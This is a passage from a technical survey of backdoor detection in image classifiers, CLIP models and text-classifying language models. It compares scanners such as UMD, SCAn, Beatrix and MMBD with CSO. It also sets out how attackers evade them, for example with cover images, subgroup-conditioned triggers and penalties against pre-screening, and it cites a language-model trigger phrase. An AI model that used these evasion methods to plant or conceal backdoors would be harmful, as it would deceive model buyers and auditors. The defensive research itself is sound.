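1. Take clean images of the source class and clean images of the target class. Find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping their values between the two kinds of image also swaps the model's answers. Call this set M₁.
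2. Take the source images with and without the trigger, and find the smallest such set in the same way. Call it M₂.

Each set is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per neuron, where 1 means a full swap and smaller values mean a partial one. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if the sets overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, imagine a layer with five neurons and M₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5). A trigger with M₂ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) has an overlap of 1.8, which is 100% of the smaller set, so it is natural. One with M₂ = (0, 0.2, 1, 1, 0) has an overlap of 0.2, or 9% of the smaller set, and EX-RAY reports a planted trigger.

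The optimisation sometimes finds different neurons for the same difference. A second check therefore exchanges the sets, using M₂ to swap clean source and target images and M₁ to swap images with and without the trigger. If the model's answers switch as intended more than 80% of the time in all of these swaps, the trigger also counts as natural. EX-RAY passes a model if every trigger found in it is natural.

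Liu and colleagues require the swap to work both ways because a one-way comparison can mislead. In a clean round 3 model, they looked only for neurons that would turn source images into target ones. The set found for the trigger and the set found for the two classes shared just one neuron, although the trigger visibly resembled the target's central symbol. When the swap had to work both ways, the two sets overlapped heavily.

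EX-RAY was applied to the output of ABS on the same TrojAI models with polygon triggers. ABS was set to accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged by ABS | 218 of 552 | 208 of 504 | 355 of 504 |
| Still flagged after EX-RAY | 19 | 46 | 53 |
| Backdoored models flagged by ABS | 254 of 276 | 235 of 252 | 137 of 143 |
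| Still flagged after EX-RAY | 198 | 200 | 105 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms. It also discarded 15% to 23% of the correct detections, and up to 30% among models with filter triggers. Liu and colleagues call the increase in missed backdoors small, which understates the problem for a security tool. Still, the filtering raised the share of flagged models that had a backdoor from 28% to 66% in round 4 and from 54% to 91% in round 2.

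EX-RAY helped Neural Cleanse less. On round 2 models, Neural Cleanse alone flagged 332 of the 552 clean models and 180 of the backdoored ones. Adding EX-RAY, which can't recover backdoors that the first scanner missed, cut the false alarms to 73 but also reduced correct detections to 127, fewer than half of the backdoored models.

Overall accuracy with ABS was 88%, 87% and 86% in the three rounds, slightly below the full K-Arm's 89%, 91% and 89% on the same sets of models. K-Arm's simpler check therefore did at least as well here, although Liu and colleagues chose their settings to produce as many natural triggers as possible. When they tuned ABS and EX-RAY together for the hidden test sets, the combination matched K-Arm, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.89 or 0.90 in all three rounds.

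One EX-RAY experiment tested only source-specific backdoors, using six ImageNet models with the same type of backdoor as in K-Arm's test and 17 clean models. ABS flagged all six backdoored models and 16 of the clean ones. Filtering its results with EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to three but lost one real detection. Shen and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy for ABS on this type of backdoor without a filter. The limit on trigger size may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues set it at 4,000 pixels because they found that this attack needed a 60-by-60-pixel patch to work reliably.

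The errors Liu and colleagues examined show how comparing features can fail. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any disturbance caused the model to classify one as the other. ABS found a trigger that resembled neither sign, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the source and target signs differed in border color, one red and the other white. The attacker's polygon trigger was also red, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as a natural feature.

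Confined backdoors may be harder for EX-RAY in general, because it is designed to dismiss triggers that work by imitating the target's features. Tang and colleagues found that training with cover images gave triggered images and genuine target images similar representations inside the network. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained CIFAR-10 models to produce similar internal activity for triggered and target images. The combined scanner still flagged the backdoored model at every strength of this training for which the attack worked, but only by accepting more false alarms. At the strongest working setting, it flagged 13 of 20 clean models, and the backdoored model's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%.

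### Trigger inversion in later rounds

TrojAI later covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and large language models. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach and say it performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They list results for 17 rounds. In the first four image rounds, the team from Purdue University, which developed K-Arm and EX-RAY, scored between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from the research institute SRI scored between 0.88 and 0.93 in rounds 2 to 4, but a team from Indiana University scored only 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61, so reconstructing a trigger doesn't guarantee a good detector.

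Each of these scores covers a whole round, including both universal and source-specific backdoors. Some of the best scores are also weak evidence that trigger inversion works. SRI's perfect scores on game-playing agents appear to come from a method that measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its inputs, which Reese and colleagues say doesn't explicitly invert triggers. Purdue's perfect score on language models came from reconstructing the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger.

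Object detection made the search for pairs even harder, because a picture contains several objects and the model proposes many boxes around them. Neural Cleanse, ABS and other existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in the first of these rounds, when the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's scanner, ODSCAN, first picks a few likely pairs of source and target classes, much as K-Arm's pre-screening does, and then gradually narrows down the boxes. It finished in a few hundred seconds and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models from two rounds.

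Reese and colleagues write that false alarms remained "a major issue" throughout the programme. The teams had to build filters to remove them, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications. Reese and colleagues also note, among other limits, that trigger inversion needs computing power and careful tuning, and that it assumes the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the network's features. They add that it has difficulty when several triggers share a target or when a trigger looks like ordinary data.

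The tuning also depended on the hundreds of labelled models that the programme supplied for most of the image rounds. SRI's image scanner, for instance, extracts the shape and colour of each recovered trigger and passes them to a second network, trained on known clean and backdoored models to judge them. The scanner's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of models available for training.

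## Tests with many class pairs and with conditions finer than a class

Searching by pair drops the assumption that a trigger works on every class. It still relies on two assumptions that attackers can violate: that only a few of the K(K − 1) pairs have a backdoor, and that the trigger works on nearly every image of a source class.

### One trigger with several targets

The same white square could turn 7s into 4s, 3s into 8s and 0s into 6s. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, call this an X2X attack, in which a single trigger works on any number of source classes, each with an assigned target. The attacker chooses a set of ordered pairs (s, t), with s different from t. No source class can appear in two pairs, because the model cannot give one triggered image two labels. Several sources may share a target, so the universal backdoor and the ordinary source-specific backdoor are special cases.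 An X2X attack can also use every class as a source, with no two sharing a target.

A label search has its usual difficulty when each target has only one source. Even if the trigger leaks and the masks shrink, there can be so many small masks that none is an outlier. In the invented scan of a ten-digit model, label 4's mask of 12 scored 5.7. If the next three smallest masks are also changed to 12, each of the four still scores about 3.6, well above the threshold of 2. Changing a fifth lowers the median from 71 to 42 and raises the MAD from 11 to 30, so the score falls to 0.67. Real masks vary more than these, and Neural Cleanse already failed when more than 8 of 43 traffic signs had backdoors of their own.

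Pairs are less exposed to this problem because one trigger can affect at most K of the K(K − 1) pairs. That is 10 of 90 for ten classes and 43 of 1,806 for the traffic signs, so the median hardly moves. Affected pairs can still distort other parts of a pair scanner. For a ten-class model, the pair detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis excludes only the nine most suspicious pairs from its estimate of normal sizes. If the trigger affects ten pairs, one of them stays in the estimate. Three separate triggers, each sending every other class to its own target, would affect 27 pairs, and 18 of them would stay in.

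Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) built an attack with three triggers, hidden in the red, green and blue channels of the image, in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model a highest anomaly index of 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model, and flagged neither. On ten classes from another data set, it flagged the backdoored model but identified the target labels as 0, 2 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2. By the arithmetic above, three small masks out of ten should still stand out. The triggers' faintness probably matters more here than their number, because Neural Cleanse looks for patches.

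### How UMD groups pairs that belong together

UMD stands for unsupervised model detection. "Unsupervised" means the defender sets the threshold without a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. UMD's first author, Zhen Xiang, also led the work on the pair detector and L-RED.

Like any other pair search, the method first takes each ordered pair of classes and looks for the smallest trigger that sends 90% of the clean source images to the target. It runs the whole procedure twice, once with the pair detector's search for faint perturbations, using 10 images per class, and once with Neural Cleanse's search for patches, using 20.

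It then tries each recovered trigger on all the other pairs. The transferability from pair a to pair b, written T(a→b), is the share of images from b's source class that the model assigns to b's target class when a's recovered trigger is added. If the white square turns 7s into 4s and 3s into 8s, the trigger recovered from the 7s should resemble the square, so it should also turn 3s into 8s. There is no reason to expect the same of a natural feature. For example, a dog's nose that turns cats into dogs won't turn trucks into ships. Ten classes give 90 × 89 = 8,010 of these values, and computing them requires no further optimisation.

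Xiang and colleagues prove that transferability from one backdoored pair to another is at least as high as from a backdoored pair to an innocent one. The proof assumes a perfectly successful attack and perfect trigger inversion, and even then the two values may be equal. Real searches often recover a pattern that differs from the attacker's, so experiments are needed to show whether the gap is wide enough to use.

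The next step is to find a set A of pairs that respond strongly to one another's triggers, while pairs outside the set do not. UMD scores a candidate set by

H(A) = (weakest link inside A) − (strongest response outside A)

The weakest link is the lowest average transferability of any pair in A to and from the other pairs in A. The strongest response is the highest average transferability from the pairs in A to any pair outside A.

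Suppose three pairs share a trigger, with a transferability of 0.9 among themselves and 0.1 to and from everything else. A set containing only two of them scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because their transferability with the third pair, outside the set, is just as high. All three together score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Adding a pair without the trigger brings a transferability of 0.1 into the set and lowers the score to about zero. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that have a very high transferability and keeps adding whichever pair gives the highest score, up to K pairs. It never puts two pairs with the same source in one set. It then selects the highest-scoring set it found along the way, and repeats the process from five starting points.

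This procedure returns a set even for a clean model, so UMD still has to judge whether the set is suspicious. It takes the reciprocal 1/z of each trigger size z and calculates

r = (median of 1/z inside A − median of 1/z outside A) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/z outside A)

The selected pairs don't contribute to the MAD, so a group of backdoored pairs can't widen the spread and hide itself. Using the median of the group also means that one natural feature with a tiny trigger isn't enough to raise an alarm. UMD reports a backdoor if r exceeds

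Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/n))

where n is the number of pairs outside A and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The threshold is about 3.2 for a ten-class model with five selected pairs, and about 4.0 for a 43-class model with twenty.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored models and 30 clean ones. The models classified CIFAR-10 images, German traffic signs, or Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The trigger was either a faint X across the whole image or a small, randomly coloured patch in a random place. On each data set, one group of models had a universal backdoor, another had a backdoor that randomly reshuffled all the classes, and three had backdoors with intermediate numbers of class pairs. Two Imagenette groups include no models with the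 patch trigger because that attack mostly failed.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored models per column. "Pairs" are sources with a target each.

| Detector | Universal | 2 pairs | 5 pairs | 8 pairs | 10 pairs | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Pair detector | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% | threshold set for about 95% |
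| UMD | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 90% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 40% of the clean models, a larger share than in any of the groups with several pairs, so its detections in those groups are not evidence of a backdoor. The pair detector's detection rate was low from the start because half of the models had patch triggers, which the change it adds reproduces poorly.

K-Arm's decline from 100% to 45% is harder to explain. Its decision depends on whether the smallest mask is below a fixed size, so other small masks should not affect it. But the attacks were also weaker. The trigger worked on about 98% to nearly 100% of source images in the universal models, but on only 87% to 91% when all ten classes had different targets. K-Arm as published requires 99% success, which the attacker's own trigger would no longer achieve, so the mask would have to be larger. UMD's 90% requirement suited these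 attacks better. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the required success rate and not from the grouping of pairs.

Across the five kinds of attack, UMD detected an average of 91% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10, 91% on the traffic signs and 85% on Imagenette. K-Arm detected 74%, 87% and 77%, even though the researchers chose its threshold using the correct answers.

UMD flagged 4 of the 30 clean models, or 13%, when the intended rate was 5%. Some of the excess arises because UMD flags a model if either of its two searches reports a backdoor, and two tests at 5% can together flag nearly 10% of clean models. Because of the excess, UMD and K-Arm were not compared at equal false-alarm rates. When Xiang and colleagues made UMD's threshold strict enough that it flagged none of the ten clean Imagenette models, its average detection rate there fell to 75%, slightly below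 K-Arm's. The same strictness lowered the detection rate by only two percentage points on each of the other data sets, where one clean model in ten was still flagged.

UMD can also identify which pairs the attacker chose. In the models it flagged correctly, it found 88% to 100% of the pairs on CIFAR-10, 72% to 90% on the traffic signs and 65% to 96% on Imagenette. This is accurate enough to help repair the models. Retraining the flagged CIFAR-10 models on correctly labelled images with the recovered triggers cut average attack success to at most 11.2%, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

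### Where the improvement comes from

To see what the grouping adds, Xiang and colleagues removed it and applied a plain outlier test to all 90 trigger sizes. The plain test flagged all 40 backdoored models, which each had 2 to 10 backdoored class pairs and used the faint X as their trigger. It also flagged all ten clean models, even at a confidence level of 99.9%. A version that used transferability only to check individual suspicious pairs still flagged six clean models at the normal confidence level. The full method flagged one clean model and detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models.

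In a ten-class model, a pair-level outlier test still detected a backdoor with several target classes. But it also flagged every clean model, because of natural features. UMD's main contribution is to distinguish a trigger shared by several class pairs from small, unrelated patterns.

Natural features can still mislead UMD when innocent pairs share a target. A pattern that looks like part of a dog may make the classifier label both cats and deer as dogs, and so show high transferability. This happens more often when the search uses many images, because the recovered trigger then tends to contain ordinary features of the target class. UMD therefore works best with few images (but more than one), whereas the pair detector needed at least ten per class to be reliable. For a new data set, the advice is to start with 15 or more images per class and halve the number until triggers transfer between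 only a limited number of pairs.

The grouping doesn't reduce the number of searches. On a single graphics processor, a scan took about 0.3 hours for CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours for the traffic signs and 4.3 hours for Imagenette, which has as few pairs as CIFAR-10 but much larger images. The Imagenette scan took nearly three minutes per pair, and at that rate a model with 1,000 classes would take more than five years. Xiang and colleagues suggest speeding up the searches with K-Arm's warm-up or L-RED's weights, but did not try either.

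### UMD against other attacks

Xiang and colleagues also ran UMD on four attacks that they describe as adaptive, with ten CIFAR-10 models for each. It detected all ten models with sample-specific triggers, all ten with three separate triggers and targets, eight of the ten with a single source-target pair, and six of the ten in which the poisoned training images kept their correct labels. For the models with three triggers, they extended UMD to select five groups of pairs instead of one, and it correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers but also reported two false ones. In a further test with a trigger blended into the image, UMD detected 90% of the models, whether the backdoor had two pairs or ten.

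All of these attacks existed before UMD. The results show that the method handles a range of triggers, but not how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

The result for a single pair depends on leakage. UMD always selects at least two pairs, so it would have nothing to group if a backdoor with one source and one target were perfectly confined. In these models the trigger also redirected more than 80% of the images of some classes that the attacker had not chosen, which gave UMD the additional pairs it needed. Cover images would remove most of these extra pairs. An attacker could also give each pair its own trigger and confine it with cover images, so that no two pairs shared a trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested neither case, and the eight detections out of ten are weak evidence of how UMD would handle them.

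### Triggers that work on only part of a class

Published attacks have also tied the trigger to subgroups within a class, or to features that images of any class can have. *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gave each of four subgroups of one class its own trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged three of the four when it had the true subgroups, but none when the defender had to guess them. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made the trigger work only when the image also had a feature such as rain or eyeglasses. Neural Cleanse missed all 20 of the backdoored models tested.

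A pair search fails on these backdoors for much the same reason that a label search fails on source-specific ones. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem. Suppose the white square turns only barred 7s into 4s, and three of the defender's ten clean 7s have the bar. The square then flips 30% of the sample, far short of the 80% to 99% that pair scanners require. The mask has to grow until it also flips the plain 7s, and the lower bound on trigger size applies again, one level down:

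δ(s→t) ≥ the largest δ(u→t) over all subgroups u of class s

For plain 7s, this size can be as large as in a clean model.

The search can also miss a backdoor when every 7 is vulnerable, but 7s with a crossbar need a different trigger from plain 7s. Each subgroup has a small trigger, but neither trigger works on the whole of a mixed sample. A pattern containing both triggers might work and would still be fairly small, so the search misses this backdoor only if the combined pattern fails to activate it.

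Lowering the required success rate to 30% brings back an earlier problem, because a pattern for a clean class pair then has to flip only the easiest 30% of that pair's images. A scanner could instead use a very small sample, which might contain only barred 7s. The chance of this is 9% with two images, but small patterns often flip two images in a clean model too.

The defender could instead search each subgroup separately, just as pair scanners search each source class separately. But there is no fixed list of subgroups as there is of classes, which each have their own network output. The defender could divide the 7s by bar, slant, size or thickness of stroke, or by some unnamed mixture of these. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations. If the defender ignored features and tried every non-empty subset of a set of ten images, each class pair would take 1,023 searches, or about 92,000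 for a ten-class model. With twenty images, each pair would take more than a million. Finer divisions also leave fewer images in each search and create more opportunities for a false alarm.

When the condition is a feature that many classes share, grouping images by that feature is more useful than grouping them by class. If a trigger works on any traffic sign photographed in rain, a label search that used only rainy pictures could find it. But the defender would first have to think of rain and have enough rainy pictures.

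The attacker is limited too, because the network must be able to recognise the subgroup and a narrow condition leaves fewer inputs on which the backdoor works. But an attacker who can choose the input, for example by putting on glasses, loses little from a narrow condition. The defender can't use these limits to decide where to stop dividing either.

### Attacks on a particular step of the scanner

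Attackers can also use whole classes as sources and design the trigger to interfere with the scanner's search. *CASSOCK*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that a version of Neural Cleanse extended to class pairs worked against an ordinary source-specific backdoor but detected fewer than 3% of the backdoors in two variants whose triggers borrow features of the target class.

Shen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own scanner, K-Arm. Its pre-screening relies on the target class's score for clean source images, so they trained CIFAR-10 models with a penalty on that score and varied the penalty's strength.

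| Strength of the penalty | Model accuracy | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 40% |

At a strength of 1,000, accuracy fell to 35.4% and the backdoor no longer worked at all.

Hiding from the pre-screening this way lowers accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect could reject the model before scanning it, but a buyer may not know this. Even without the loss, these models were only 80% accurate, while the clean CIFAR-10 models in the UMD experiments reached about 93%. A buyer who would accept 80% accuracy might also accept 71%.

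The test does not show that every way of hiding a backdoor must reduce accuracy this much. The penalty was simple, and an attacker with more time could look for a method that lowers the target's scores with less damage. An attacker with a single source class would need to lower them only on images of that class, which might leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The test also used only ten models, so the detection rates of 70% and 40% are rough estimates.

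A defender who suspects this kind of attack can skip the pre-screening, but the scan will be much slower. Skipping it would presumably recover some of the missed backdoors, but the experiment did not test this. Shen and colleagues say it is unclear how an attacker would target K-Arm's other parts, the scheduler that divides up the time and the trigger search itself, and they leave both to future work.

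## Evidence from activations and class margins instead of trigger size

K-Arm and Neural Cleanse both treat a small trigger as the sign of a backdoor. But an attacker can choose a large trigger, and a small one can exist between two classes with no backdoor, so some researchers look for other signs. A backdoor changes the network's internal activations, and it may make the network unusually confident in the target class.

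Defenses that look for evidence other than trigger size can still fail on source-specific backdoors. One such defense, Activation Clustering, takes all the images that the network assigns to a class and tests whether their internal representations form two clusters. Tang and colleagues ran it on traffic-sign networks whose backdoors they had made source-specific with cover images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the target classes, it also flagged 77.5% of the non-target classes. At the same detection rate for universal backdoors, it flagged none. Cover images make the representations of triggered and genuine target images similar, so the two clusters merge.

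### SCAn: one group of images or two

Tang and colleagues designed their own detector, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), for this situation. It uses all the classes together to learn how much images of the same thing normally differ. In face recognition, one part of an image's representation reflects who the person is, and another reflects pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that this second part varies in the same way for every class. The representation r of an image from class t is then

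r = μ(t) + ε

where μ(t) is the centre of the class and ε is the variation. If the images labelled 4 include some 7s with a white square, that class has two centres instead of one. SCAn tests for this as follows:

1. Estimate the usual spread of ε from a set of clean images.
2. For each class, divide the suspect images into two groups at random. Calculate the centre of each group, reassign the images to the group they fit better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
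3. Calculate how much better two centres fit the images than one. This is J, the total squared distance to the single centre minus the total squared distance to the two centres, with distances measured relative to the usual spread.
4. Standardise the J values and flag any class whose value is an extreme outlier, using the median and the MAD as Neural Cleanse does.

Suppose each representation is a single number with a usual spread of 1. A clean class has the values −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. One centre gives a total squared distance of 4, and the best two centres give 1, so J, the difference, is 3. The target class has −1, 0 and 1 from genuine images and 3, 4 and 5 from triggered ones. One centre gives 28 and the best two give 4, so J is 24. Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn compares J across classes.

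Measuring distance relative to the usual spread helps detect source-specific backdoors. A small shift counts heavily if it is in a direction where ordinary images hardly vary, even when a plot of the class shows a single cluster.

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with other defences on backdoors with one source class and cover images. The table shows the share of uninfected classes or images that each method flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the infected ones. SentiNet cuts out the region of an image that most influences the network's prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether their predicted class changes too. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the predicted class stays the same.

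| Method | Judges | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Classes | 77.5% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | Classes | 0.15% | 0% |
| SentiNet | Single images | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | Single images | 75.4% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, given the source class | Single images | 54.2% | 11.3% |
| SCAn | Single images | 0.32% | 0.47% |

On the traffic signs, SCAn raises about one false alarm for every 16 networks. STRIP did poorly even when the researchers gave it the source class and had it blend each image only with images from that class. Blending two signs apparently destroys some of the features that the backdoor needs alongside the trigger.

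For this comparison, SCAn used 1,000 clean images, or about 23 per traffic sign and 100 per CIFAR-10 class. In another test, it still identified the target class when clean images made up only 0.3% of the data set. It also worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were contaminated.

However, the attacks in the comparison used many poisoned images. The traffic-sign attacker added 800 mislabelled images to a target class, when an average class has about 900 images. In CIFAR-10, the attacker added 1,000 to a class of 5,000. A smaller second group would be harder to detect, and an attacker may not need a large one. Yang and colleagues later planted a single-source backdoor in CIFAR-10 with about 50 mislabelled images and about 50 cover images.

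The more basic limitation is that SCAn can find the second group only if it has triggered images to examine. A defender who holds the suspect training set may have them, but a company that has downloaded a finished model does not. The company could run SCAn on incoming images once the model is in service. But Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably recognise more, and by then the attacker has used the backdoor dozens of times.

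### Beatrix: which features occur together

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this delay and SCAn's statistical assumptions. SCAn models representations with a normal distribution, but about 60% of the features in the paper's test did not follow one. SCAn also looks for a difference between two averages, but some backdoors barely change the average.

Their detector, Beatrix, examines how features occur together. An image network has many channels, each of which records where in the image a certain feature appears. If v holds the activity of every channel at every position, the Gram matrix is

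G = v · vᵀ

Each entry of G is the product of two channels' activities at each position, summed over all positions, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Suppose there are only two positions, and in a clean image both channels have activity (1, 0). The entry for the pair is then 1. If the first channel has activity (1, 0) and the second (0, 1) in a triggered image, the entry is 0, even though each channel's total activity is the same as before.

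Beatrix also calculates versions of G from higher powers of the activity, which give more weight to the strongest responses. For each entry and each class, it finds the median and the MAD over clean images and treats values within ten MADs of the median as normal. For a new image, Beatrix averages how far the entries fall outside the normal ranges for the class that the network assigned to the image. The defender can set the threshold for this average so that, for example, 95% of clean images pass.

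The main comparisons in the Beatrix paper concern sample-specific triggers. Ma and colleagues trained 43 traffic-sign networks with such triggers, each with a different target class. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes and wrongly flagged about 6 others, while SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged about 41. The two methods performed almost equally well on universal backdoors.

These results don't show how well Beatrix detects source-specific backdoors, since a sample-specific trigger can still work on inputs from every class. The closest test used an attack that made the model classify inputs from each class as the next class in the list, so each target class had only one source class. Every class was infected, so none stood out. Ma and colleagues could still tell that something was wrong with the model, because most classes had much higher raw scores than clean classes in other models.

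Beatrix may cope with a confined trigger because it compares an image only with clean images of the class the network chose. It therefore never has to identify the source class or find a pattern that works on other classes. But cover images create a resemblance between triggered and genuine target images, and this resemblance might extend to the Gram matrix.

Beatrix needs access to the network's internal activations, about 30 clean images per class (although it still worked with eight) and, like SCAn, images that may contain the trigger. It does not have to collect 50 attack images first, and it checks an image in about 35 microseconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for SCAn, so it is practical for screening inputs to a model in use. Neither method can replace a scan of the model alone, because both need triggered images to detect a backdoor.

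### Searching for an unusually large margin

MMBD (2024) is a scanner that needs only the model and no clean images. It runs K searches, one for each class t. Each search starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts the pixels to maximise the margin, which is the network's score for t minus its highest score for any other class. The idea is that training on a trigger makes the network overconfident in the target class, so that class can reach an abnormally large margin.

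Some innocent classes can reach large margins too, because they have strong features of their own. Yang and colleagues try to remove this effect with class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO, the penalty that also improved their results with the pair detector. It has two steps:

1. Use about ten clean images of class t to learn a mask over the features in one of the network's last layers. The features that the mask keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and those that it leaves out should not.
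2. Repeat the margin search with a penalty for resembling the masked features of those clean images. The search now maximises

margin(z) − λ · C(z)

where z is the image under construction and C(z) is its average cosine similarity to the clean images' masked features, with negative similarities counted as zero. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

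A simple linear model shows why this should help. Suppose a network scores each class by a weighted sum of two features. A non-target class has weights (3, 0). The target class has weights (2, 1), where the 2 comes from its ordinary images and the 1 from the trigger. If the search can use any feature vector of length 1, the highest possible score is 3 for the non-target class and about 2.2 for the target class. When the search has to avoid the first feature, these maximums fall to 0 and 1, so the target class scores higher.

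Yang and colleagues also added the penalty to Neural Cleanse. The next table compares the penalised scanners on CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class and cover images.

| Detector | Searches | Patch | Chessboard | One pixel | Blended | Clean scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 10 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| MMBD with CSO | 10 | 70% | 66% | 94% | 78% | 4% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 10 | 66% | 54% | 38% | 74% | 30% |
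| Pair detector with CSO | 90 | 16% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 28% |

The improved margin search is therefore one of the few scanners with published results on confined backdoors. It runs one search per target, but unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not require a pattern to work on images from all the other classes. It builds its own image, which can include features of the source class if they help. The pair detector found more of the chessboard and blended backdoors, but it needed 100 clean images per class instead of ten and raised seven times as many false alarms.

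The results were weaker with more classes. On traffic-sign models with seven source classes and cover images, MMBD with CSO detected 44% to 92% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger, and flagged 14% of clean scans. On photographs in 40 classes, it detected 30% to 80% and flagged 12%. Detection also varied by network, falling for the confined patch in CIFAR-10 from 70% to 36% on VGG-16, an older design, and to 20% on a vision transformer.

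Yang and colleagues then varied the number of cover images with the patch as the trigger, keeping the mislabelled images at 0.1% of the training data.

| Cover images (share of training data) | 0% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 54% | 29% | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| Detected by MMBD with CSO | 96% | 76% | 70% | 62% | 46% |

Detection fell as leakage fell, even though this search uses no source images. A likely reason is that cover images weaken the trigger when it appears by itself. Tang and colleagues found that without cover images, the trigger works even in pictures of nothing in particular. This makes it easy to find with a search that builds an image from scratch. Once the network responds only to the trigger and the features of a 7 together, the search has to find both.

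Leakage cannot be the only factor in detection, because the margin search found the confined one-pixel backdoor in 94% of scans even though it leaked into just 4% of other images. Its attacker had mislabelled 3% of the training data, 30 times as much as for the patch, which probably left a stronger trace. Yang and colleagues used as little poisoned data as possible in all these attacks, so detection rates may be higher against less careful attackers.

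### Language models

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models that classify text by answering with one word from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The scanner looks for words that make the model give a certain answer when added to clean examples. One of the triggers in the paper is the phrase "Tell me seriously".

Natural features are a major problem here, because adding "masterpiece" to a bad review also pushes the answer towards "positive". In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked only 830th among roughly 30,000 candidate words by its effect on the margin. Li and colleagues therefore penalise words that move the model's internal representation of a text towards those of genuine target-class examples. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second.

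They tested the scanner on questions sorted into seven topics. On Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, the more thorough of the scanner's two versions identified the right target in 38 of 40 backdoored models and flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, it identified the right target in none of the 40 and flagged all ten clean models.

All the backdoors in the seven-topic models were universal, so the scanner's performance on source-specific ones is unknown. It may miss them, because it runs one search per answer and averages the margin over examples from all the other classes. Suppose a trigger moves every question from one topic to the target and doesn't affect the other five topics. If the model is always fully confident, the average margin is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67, whereas a universal trigger would reach 1. A word that slightly favours the target on every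 topic could score higher than the real trigger.

Li and colleagues note that a simple change to the formula would let the scanner search for a single source and target. Their experiments on film reviews are somewhat encouraging. The reviews have only two classes, so every search already uses examples from a single source class, and the thorough version of the scanner detected 77 of 80 backdoored versions of one small model, Flan-T5-small, with no false alarms. But with two classes, there is no third class to which a trigger could leak, and there are only two source-target pairs on which the scanner could make a mistake.

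Seven topics would require 42 pair searches instead of seven. The thorough version took 1,400 minutes for two searches on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so 42 would take about 20 days at that rate. The faster version, which searches among numerical representations of words instead of actual words, took 20 minutes for two searches, so 42 would take about seven hours.

### CLIP models

*CLIP-Inspector* presents a scanner for versions of CLIP that an outside provider has adapted to a customer's classes. The provider trains a small extra network that adjusts the text description of each class to suit the image, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network.

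For each candidate class, the scanner searches for a faint pattern that maximises the margin on 1,000 unlabelled images, none of which belong to the candidate classes. The pattern may not change any colour value by more than 4/255. This limit is fixed in advance, as in Xiang and colleagues' detector for visible triggers. A class is suspicious if its pattern redirects many new images and the search found it easily. The scanner reports a backdoor if one class's combined score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

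It classified 47 of 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and flagging one of the ten clean ones. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The four attacks in these tests used triggers meant to work on any image, including images unrelated to any of the classes. The scanner's performance on source-specific backdoors is unknown. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches once per target for a pattern that works on the whole pool of images, but its pool contains no images of the source class. It might still detect a leaky backdoor that also responds to unrelated pictures. An attacker could try to prevent this by using unrelated pictures as cover images.

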